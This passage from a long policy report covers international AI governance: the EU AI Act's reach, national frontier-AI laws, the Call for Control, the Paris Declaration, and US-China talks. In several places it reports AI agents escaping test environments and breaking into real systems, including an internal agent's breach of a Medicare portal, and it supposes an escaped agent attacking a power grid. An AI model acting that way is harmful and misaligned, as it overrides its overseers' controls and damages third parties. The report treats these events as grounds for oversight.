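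One reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the omnibus was meant to allow time for them. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but European standards bodies must define what that means in practice. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for producing them.

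The omnibus added to the Act but postponed the part that researchers had most expected to spread. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The prohibitions, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Checking a forecast from 2022

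When the EU AI Act was still a draft, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) concluded that companies would probably apply parts of the law worldwide and that other governments would probably copy parts of it.

Their most useful idea for AI is "early forking". If a company has to change a product early in its development to satisfy the EU, making a second version for everyone else means repeating most of the work. Suppose training a model costs €500 million, and an EU rule affects which data go into the training. A separate version for other markets could cost another €500 million, so the company would probably sell the European one everywhere. If the rule only requires a notice telling users they are talking to a machine, the company can switch the notice off outside Europe for almost nothing.

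| Forecast in 2022 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply some high-risk rules worldwide, especially for medical devices and managing workers | Too early to tell, because the rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| The EU may add duties for general-purpose models, and these could spread | The EU added them, but large developers already had similar policies |
| Companies may label AI content outside the EU too | Some do, but China also requires labels |
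| The EU's requirements for high-risk systems may become the global gold standard | The technical standards are late |
| The US government is unlikely to copy the EU, but California might | There is no federal law on frontier AI, and California wrote its own |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | China has mostly continued with its own rules |

Siegmann and Anderljung were right about American federal law, and right that the EU might extend the Act to general-purpose models. Their more confident predictions, about high-risk products, are still untested. Postponement has probably made them less likely to come true, because other countries now have more time to write different rules.

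They also counted the EU's skill at writing and enforcing rules as an advantage, which now looks too optimistic given the late standards and the small evaluation unit. Even in 2022, the expected cost of compliance was a reason for doubt, since expensive rules spread less easily. The Commission estimated that the rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned gave a figure as high as 17%.

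### Comparing the laws

Several governments have passed AI laws since the EU did. The table compares what they require of the most capable models. The EU row draws on the Code of Practice where the Act is vague.

| Law | Threshold | Testing | Incident reporting | Outside evaluation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 operations | Required | First report within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Normally required under the Code | €15 million or 3% of turnover, if higher |
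| **California, SB 53** | 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Companies publish their own safety framework and must follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required, but companies must disclose whether they used it | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from 2027)** | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
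| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | 10^26 operations | Companies assess and reduce risks | Companies must have a system for handling incidents | Not required | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| **Japan, AI Promotion Act** | None | None | None | None | None |
| **China, generative AI rules** | None based on computing; covers services for the public | Security assessment before launch for services that could sway public opinion | General cybersecurity rules | Regulators review the assessment | Depends on other laws |

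The thresholds suggest that the EU's law was not the main template. President Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order of October 2023, before EU negotiators agreed on 10^25. California, New York and South Korea all chose the higher figure, although President Trump had revoked the order before the three laws took their final form. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be risky in the EU but falls below the threshold in the other three places.

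The best evidence of copying comes from two American states. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she and legislators had agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's SB 53, and her office said it built on California's framework. This is an example of the California effect, though California's law was fairly easy to follow because both laws cover the same few companies, which had already started preparing for SB 53.

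Evidence that California borrowed from the EU is weaker. Both require large developers to have a written plan for managing severe risks, but leading companies had such plans before either law. The two laws also define AI in similar words because both adapted the OECD's definition. In 2025 California legislators postponed a separate law on labelling AI content to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's labelling rules began. The shared date is probably not a coincidence and is a small sign of coordination.

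South Korea's law looks more like the EU's. It has special rules for "high-impact" AI, much like the EU's high-risk category, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Korean legislators introduced their first AI bill in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the final law has no list of banned uses. Its fines are too small to worry a large developer. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, also sorts AI systems by risk. These similar categories show that the EU's approach is well known, but they do not mean that these countries will hold frontier developers to the EU's standards.

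Japan did not follow the EU's approach. Its 2025 law promotes AI research and use, and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate harm and give advice, but the law does not let them fine anyone. China started regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act. Chinese rules focus much more on the content a model produces for the public, including political content, than on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

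Laws with similar headings can cover different events. California's 15-day reporting deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it probably would not have counted. If it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which the law does not require to tell Australia.

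California goes further than the EU in two ways. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. They must also publish their safety frameworks, whereas much of what companies send to the EU's AI Office is confidential.

### What companies do in practice

Large developers mostly publish one safety framework for the whole world. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU's Code. It includes Meta's, although Meta refused to sign the Code. It lists no framework for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

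This looks like a de facto Brussels effect, but the timing is wrong for the EU to have started it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, all five American companies promised to publish one. The Code draws on these existing practices. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Code may still make it harder for companies to drop these practices when competition gets tougher, which would be a real effect, though hard to see.

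Companies write separate documents for separate laws. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025. This fits the idea of early forking, since documents are easy to adapt. But no major developer is known to train a separate, safer frontier model for Europe.

Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe for a time. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after launching it in most other countries. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February. In 2024, Meta withheld from European users some Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. These delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and data protection law probably explains more of them than the Act does. Still, they show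 that companies can postpone a European launch while a model spreads elsewhere, which weakens the EU's influence over how they build it.

Labelling is the most visible change since August 2026. Chatbots in the EU must tell people that they are machines, and AI-generated images, video and audio must carry marks that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One signatory, OpenAI, uses both a record of a file's origin and an invisible watermark. A mark is useful to a company only if other companies' software can read it, so companies have a practical reason to use the same system everywhere. But China has required labels since September 2025, so the EU can claim only part of the credit for labelling.

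### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU can also spread its ideas by treaty. When it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. The convention opened for signature that month, and 16 countries and the EU signed it in the first year, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Five of those countries are not members of the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

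Few signatories have ratified the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows signatures up to June 2026 but no ratification by Canada, Israel or Japan, and no date on which the convention took effect for the EU. The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs to take effect, but not towards the three of those that must come from Council of Europe members.

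Von der Leyen's claim also overstated what the convention contains. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It has no computing threshold, deadline for reporting incidents or fines. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A country could therefore join without adopting any of the EU's rules for frontier models.

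### Limited influence or a fading one

On a favourable reading, the EU influences AI worldwide, mainly by increasing transparency. Large developers label more content and have fuller documentation, and most have agreed to a detailed safety code. Even xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, though it rejected the rest. But companies had other reasons to do most of these things. Outsiders may also learn more about companies' safety plans from California's law than from the EU's rules, because California requires companies to publish them.

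A less favourable reading is that the Brussels effect has faded, though this fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for frontier models. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they applied. At the time, the US administration was criticising the EU's Code, and some of the EU's closest partners were choosing lighter laws. Foreign legislators had less reason to copy rules that the EU itself was not ready to use. But the EU left its duties for frontier models in place and started to enforce them despite American criticism.

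The evidence suggests that the EU's effect on AI practice elsewhere is limited rather than gone, although there is little proof that the EU caused the changes. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a better test. If the Commission made the two companies contain their models more securely during testing, the companies could hardly limit the change to Europe, because a model that escapes onto the internet can attack a computer in any country. Such an order would change safety practice in California more than any label has. It would also be the EU's most direct attempt so far to regulate what happens inside an American laboratory, and the United States could object much as it did to the charge on transatlantic flights.

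## What governments have agreed on AI so far

The EU can change how American laboratories work only while their owners want European customers. Rules that governments write together would not depend on a single market. Since 2019, governments have produced principles, codes, declarations and one new organisation for AI, but almost all of this is not legally binding. No published text requires developers to tell a foreign government about an accident within a fixed number of days, and Australia had no such requirement to rely on after the Medicare breach.

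### Principles, a code and a set of company promises

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 with the support of 42 governments, including the United States. They call for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and leave each government to decide what that means. China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which endorsed principles taken from the OECD's text a month later. The United States and China have therefore accepted much the same wording for seven years. The Principles' clearest effect has been on vocabulary, since both the EU and California adapted the OECD's definition of AI.

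On 30 October 2023 the G7, through its Hiroshima process, published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test models before and after release, use outside testers as well as their own, publish what their models can and can't do, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, but it does not audit them. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

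The promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more specific. Each company agreed to:

1. assess the severe risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training
2. set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable
3. publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025
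4. not develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds

The last promise requires a company to stop at a certain point, which the earlier texts did not. But each company chooses its own thresholds, much as each state chooses its own pledge under the Paris climate agreement. By February 2025 the list had grown to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

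At the Paris summit of February 2025, governments talked less about severe risks and more about jobs, energy and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, had signed the final statement by 11 February. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security.

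Both the United States and China attended the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, which promotes wider access to AI and shared tools for making it trustworthy. The declaration is voluntary and contains no request for developers to test their models.

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. They report every year on the evidence but do not recommend policies or cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments do not approve the panel's reports line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so the reports should be faster to produce and harder for governments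 to weaken. But the panel was not set up under a treaty, as the ozone treaty's scientific panel was.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a common text. This avoids deadlock, but it also means governments do not have to commit to anything.

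Meanwhile, the G7 was moving towards cooperation in smaller groups. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported in June that leaders meeting in Evian, France, had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners".

### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until then, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Ten African and 12 Asian countries signed, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

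The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent body, guided by the UN Charter, that aims to make AI safe, fair and useful to everyone. China's foreign ministry has presented it as a response to the wishes of poorer countries and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI. Neither report mentions testing rules, inspections or limits on development. The organisation looks most like the institution for widening access to AI, one of several that Ho and colleagues proposed. Countries without AI companies need that access, but providing it would not restrain China's own developers.

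China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this position in September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony in Shanghai, and the new organisation could help the UN or become a rival in which China has more influence.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

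The G20's innovation ministers issued a statement on 2 September. A group of leaders then issued a more demanding text setting out what they wanted from companies and from one another, and the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September.

President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the signatories on 21 September: leaders or ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission. They include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They referred to AI systems that had recently escaped test environments and broken into real computers, and made three requests:

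- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning an agreed level of ability.

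A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The signatories therefore had few frontier developers of their own and were mostly asking for changes at other countries' companies. They could still write the requirements into their own laws for models sold in their markets.

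France, Britain and Japan did join the next text, the three-part Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which companies signed alongside governments.

Signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or making weapons. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository, using a standard format.

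Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They will build in ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

Signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in quickly sharing information about serious ones. They will also explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Policymakers will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting and protect them from retaliation.

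Including companies seems to have weakened the Declaration. The leaders behind the Call wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In the Declaration, developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". Companies that already invite outside testers would not have to change anything, and others could argue that evaluation was not appropriate in their case.

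The promises about internal use are more valuable, because that is where many laws are weakest. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and OpenAI has signed the Declaration. But the Declaration sets no deadline for warning an affected country, and Australia was not on the list of signatories published on 10 November.

The list and the text both changed within a day:

| | Canada's version, 9 November | Dutch version, 10 November |
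|---|---|---|
| **States** | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 9: the same six, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| **Companies** | 10, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | 9: the same list without the Japanese company Sakana AI |
| **Results needed urgently** | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same three, and verification |

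The first version comes from Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the second from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Canada's version also names four signatories from civil society, including LawZero, the organisation of AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch text does not explain who would check what, so its mention of "verification" is a weak commitment. Neither list of signatories includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

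### A pact about supply chains

Some governments are cooperating on AI mainly to protect themselves from China. On 15 November, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

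The pact covers security of supply, not the safety of AI models. Better records of who makes and buys advanced chips could one day help inspectors find undeclared data centres. But China is unlikely to trust inspections that rely on information its rivals gathered to use against it.

### What the texts have in common

The table leaves out the G20 statement and the Security Council meeting. "In" and "out" refer to governments unless it mentions companies.

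| Text | Signatories, with date of count | US | China | Binding | Testing | Incident reporting | Verification | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD AI Principles, May 2019** | 42 countries (May 2019) | In | Out | No | No specific request | No | No | None |
| **Hiroshima code, October 2023** | G7 (October 2023) | In | Out | No | Yes, internal and external | Yes, in general terms | No, companies report on themselves | None |
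| **Seoul commitments, May 2024** | 16 companies (May 2024), 20 (February 2025) | Companies | Companies | No | Yes | Only general sharing of information | No | Frameworks by February 2025 |
| **Paris summit statement, February 2025** | About 60 countries (11 February 2025) | Out | In | No | No | No | No | None |
| **New Delhi declaration, February 2026** | 88 countries and organisations (21 February 2026) | In | In | No | No | No | No | None |
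| **World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026** | 29 countries (16 July 2026) | Out | In | Yes, as a founding agreement once in force | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| **Call for Control, September 2026** | 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September), 21 and the Commission (22 September) | Out | Out | No | Asks for mandatory testing | Asks states to share reports | Asks states to explore it | None |
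| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | 2 countries (26 September 2026) | In | In | No | Exchange of methods expected | Yes, with no public criteria | None announced | Next talks in November 2026 |
| **Paris Declaration, November 2026** | 6 countries and 10 companies (9 November), 9 and 9 (10 November) | Companies | Out | No | Yes, with qualifications | Yes, with no time limit | Named in one version | None |
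| **Supply-chain pact, November 2026** | 9 governments (15 November 2026) | In | Out | Not reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, appear together in only two rows of the table, the New Delhi declaration and their own bilateral arrangement. Both also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which gave developers a general responsibility to test their models. Neither has signed the more detailed Call for Control or Paris Declaration.

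This fits the theory that broad agreements tend to be shallow, but the sample is small, and whether a country signs can depend more on who governs it than on what the text says. The United States backed the Hiroshima code under President Biden but rejected the milder Paris statement under President Trump.

Only the Seoul commitments include a task that has a deadline and that outsiders can check, though they have among the fewest signatures. The New Delhi declaration has the most, with 88.

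### How well companies kept their promises

By late 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with a published framework for severe risks. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so 8 of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the framework they promised.

The deadline still seems to have prompted many of the others to publish. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, when the commitment was due. They might have written such documents eventually, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three had finished in the same fortnight without a deadline. xAI published a draft in time and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

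*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

A company can score low without having broken its Seoul commitments, because the criteria demand more than the Seoul text does. But one gap comes close to a breach. The companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would not continue, and SaferAI found that they generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

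An earlier set of promises had similar results. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and transparency, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had made public.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83% |
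| Average of all companies | 53% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. The study measures how much outsiders can confirm, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero. For a government deciding whether to trust a foreign developer, this may be more useful than a measure of how companies behave.

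Vague promises also lead to disputes that nobody can settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety document on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing such a document and named no one to decide whether a company had complied.

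These studies suggest that voluntary promises can change what companies publish, particularly when the promises have deadlines. They offer little evidence on whether companies would keep the most demanding promise, to stop developing a model. No company is known to have abandoned a frontier model because the model crossed a threshold the company had published under the Seoul commitments.

### Talks between the United States and China

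American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China began the new dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

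Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the United States and China planned to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that they made no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

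Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But these details come from American television interviews rather than a text signed by both sides.

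The leaders did sign a declaration in Shenzhen with President Putin of Russia. Its text, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, none of which mentions AI.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because a state can gain by reporting some of its own accidents. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, for example, China might take this for a deliberate attack, and the United States would badly want to explain that it was not. Governments are less likely to report failures that the other side would never notice, since they have a reason to hide them.

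According to Chow, former American officials believe the talks can give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably work this out too, and may share less about their test methods as a result.

Placing the dialogue inside trade negotiations lets each side exchange a concession on AI for one on another issue. It also means that disputes over other issues could disrupt the dialogue, much as the war in Ukraine ended cooperation on nuclear inspections. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres, three days earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

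### Autonomous weapons

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the text would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty. The decision still goes further than most of the civilian AI texts because it starts a negotiation with an end date.

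### One central body or many

These overlapping texts are roughly what *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Climate policy has one, made up of treaties, scientific panels, funds, development banks and groups of cities. The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI:

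- AI raises several different problems, such as understanding the science, widening access and limiting military uses, and one institution is unlikely to be good at all of them.
- Governments can choose different members for different tasks. Everyone might take part in the science, for example, while a few capable states work on security.
- Governments can begin with non-binding principles instead of waiting years for a treaty.

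It also describes two drawbacks. Without anyone in charge, institutions may duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them. States that dislike one institution can also turn to another or found a rival, which the paper describes as especially likely between the United States and China. It cites cyberspace as an example of how badly this can go.

Events since 2024 have borne out both the prediction and the warnings. None of the founding members that AsiaOne names for the Shanghai organisation appears on the published lists of signatories to the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. The title of a July 2026 Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describes the same trend.

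Arrangements for reporting AI incidents overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California and damages computers in France, China and Australia. The developer may have to report to both California and the EU, which have different definitions and deadlines. Under the Paris Declaration it should also share information in good time, though that requirement is vague. The US might use its new channel to warn China. Australia has none of these arrangements and might again be the last to learn of the breach.

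A single central body could replace these routes. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp studied older international institutions in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) and found that a single body can be more efficient and carry more political weight. It can also be slow and brittle, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. They concluded that design matters more than the choice between one body and many, since a badly designed central institution could be worse than a patchwork.

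Later contributions mostly favoured building on existing institutions. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argued that rivalry between states makes a powerful new institution unlikely, and that governments should instead strengthen current ones and coordinate them better. The UN's advisory body on AI reached a similar conclusion in September 2024. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small office instead of an agency, but added that states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The leaders who signed the Call for Control two years later asked only to "explore" such an institution, but they evidently thought the risks were approaching that level.

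Much of the disagreement over whether AI regulation needs a central authority disappears when each task is considered separately. Countries can agree on a common form for reporting incidents without one, and existing networks can compare testing methods. Limits on development are harder. The main obstacle is that the United States and China have not agreed to any, and a central body would not remove it. If they did agree, they could inspect each other directly, as Argentina and Brazil do for nuclear material.

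Other countries would still have good reason to want an international body. Two powers that inspect each other have no duty to tell anyone else what they find, and they might agree on limits that protect them from each other but leave other countries exposed.

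## What individual national leaders have changed

A British prime minister called the first summit on AI safety, and the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control. According to Jonas Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, showing that a leader mattered requires asking whether the talks would have ended the same way if someone with different aims had held the same position. An active leader and a successful negotiation are not enough proof.

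### The power of the chair

Game theory usually treats the parties to a negotiation as formally equal, but *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why states give one participant the powers of a chair. Large negotiations get stuck when there are too many topics or when governments hide what they would accept. A chair can put the topics in order, decide whether delegates work from one draft or several, and broker a compromise. A chair can also keep a topic from a vote. In 1999, for example, Germany used its EU presidency to delay a law its carmakers disliked on recycling old cars.

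A chair needs to know what each side would privately accept to broker a deal. Suppose two countries disagree about how quickly developers must report serious AI incidents. One publicly demands a deadline of at most 5 days but would accept 14. The other demands at least 30 days but would accept 10. Their public positions don't overlap, so the talks look hopeless. A chair who has heard both real limits in confidence knows that any deadline from 10 to 14 days would pass, and will propose 10 if they favour strict rules or 14 if they favour lenient ones.

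The voting rule limits this power. A third country that insists on at least 15 days can block the deal if decisions need consensus, but the other countries could outvote it if decisions need only a majority.

Chairs also need trust. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that negotiators let a chair mediate only if they think the chair is competent and fair. Denmark lost that trust when it chaired the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. According to *Todd Stern* (2019), Georgetown University's interview with the American climate envoy of the time, the Danes had shown a draft to a few dozen countries, and someone leaked it in the first days of the summit. Countries that had not seen it were furious, and developing countries then stayed away from meetings the Danes called.

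Tallberg's main evidence is six case studies of EU presidencies between 1999 and 2002. He chose cases in which the chair held views at one end of the range, because influence is easier to see in such cases. The cases show that a chair can shift an outcome, but not how often chairs do so. EU governments also negotiate with one another all year and accept binding laws, unlike the countries at an AI summit.

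### Frank Aiken's four years at the United Nations

Some leaders have changed an agenda without chairing anything. In September 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that countries could at least stop nuclear weapons from spreading while disarmament talks were deadlocked. He proposed that the nuclear powers not give nuclear weapons to other countries, and that those countries not make them.

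American diplomats called the idea "potentially dangerous", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies were the main obstacle. Aiken withdrew his first draft and asked only for a vote on a paragraph recognising the danger. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries, including the Western ones, abstained.

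Aiken returned with his proposal every year. He won resolutions in 1959 and 1960, though the second asked only for temporary, voluntary restraint. Opposition politicians at home complained that a tiny country had no business lecturing the great powers, and the prime minister, Seán Lemass, defended him in parliament. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, recounts how Aiken waited impatiently for President Eisenhower to leave office. Kennedy's administration was willing to overrule NATO allies' doubts.

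The 1961 resolution called for a binding agreement. Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report to Dublin by one of Aiken's diplomats, describes how the Irish got everyone to accept it:

- They showed the draft to American, British, French, Polish and Soviet officials, among others, before presenting it.
- They moved the mention of inspection from the main text to the preamble to satisfy the Soviet Union.
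- They declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution on countries refusing to host an ally's nuclear weapons. The United States and nine NATO allies voted against that resolution in committee.
- France would have abstained, so the Irish arranged for the Assembly to adopt the text without a vote.

Without Aiken, someone else would probably have raised the subject. India said it had done so in 1956, and by 1961 both superpowers had mentioned the problem in their disarmament proposals. But the Swedish resolution shows that a different sponsor could have written a text that divided NATO. Aiken's own contribution was probably his wording and persistence.

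Frank Aiken had much less to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty than with the earlier resolutions. Negotiations took another seven years, mostly in a committee that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired, and Ireland stayed out of the detailed talks. *Frank Aiken's early steps to contain nuclear proliferation* calls him the central architect of the first multilateral initiative against the spread of nuclear weapons. That is fair for the resolutions, but Aiken himself thought the will of the superpowers mattered most for the treaty.

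### Obama and Xi before the Paris Agreement

On 12 November 2014, a year before the Paris climate summit, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop growing around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels by then. According to the White House, China had never before agreed to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions.

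A member of Stern's staff, rather than either president, suggested a joint announcement after Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what to try next with China. Stern doubted that China would want to be seen acting alongside the United States.

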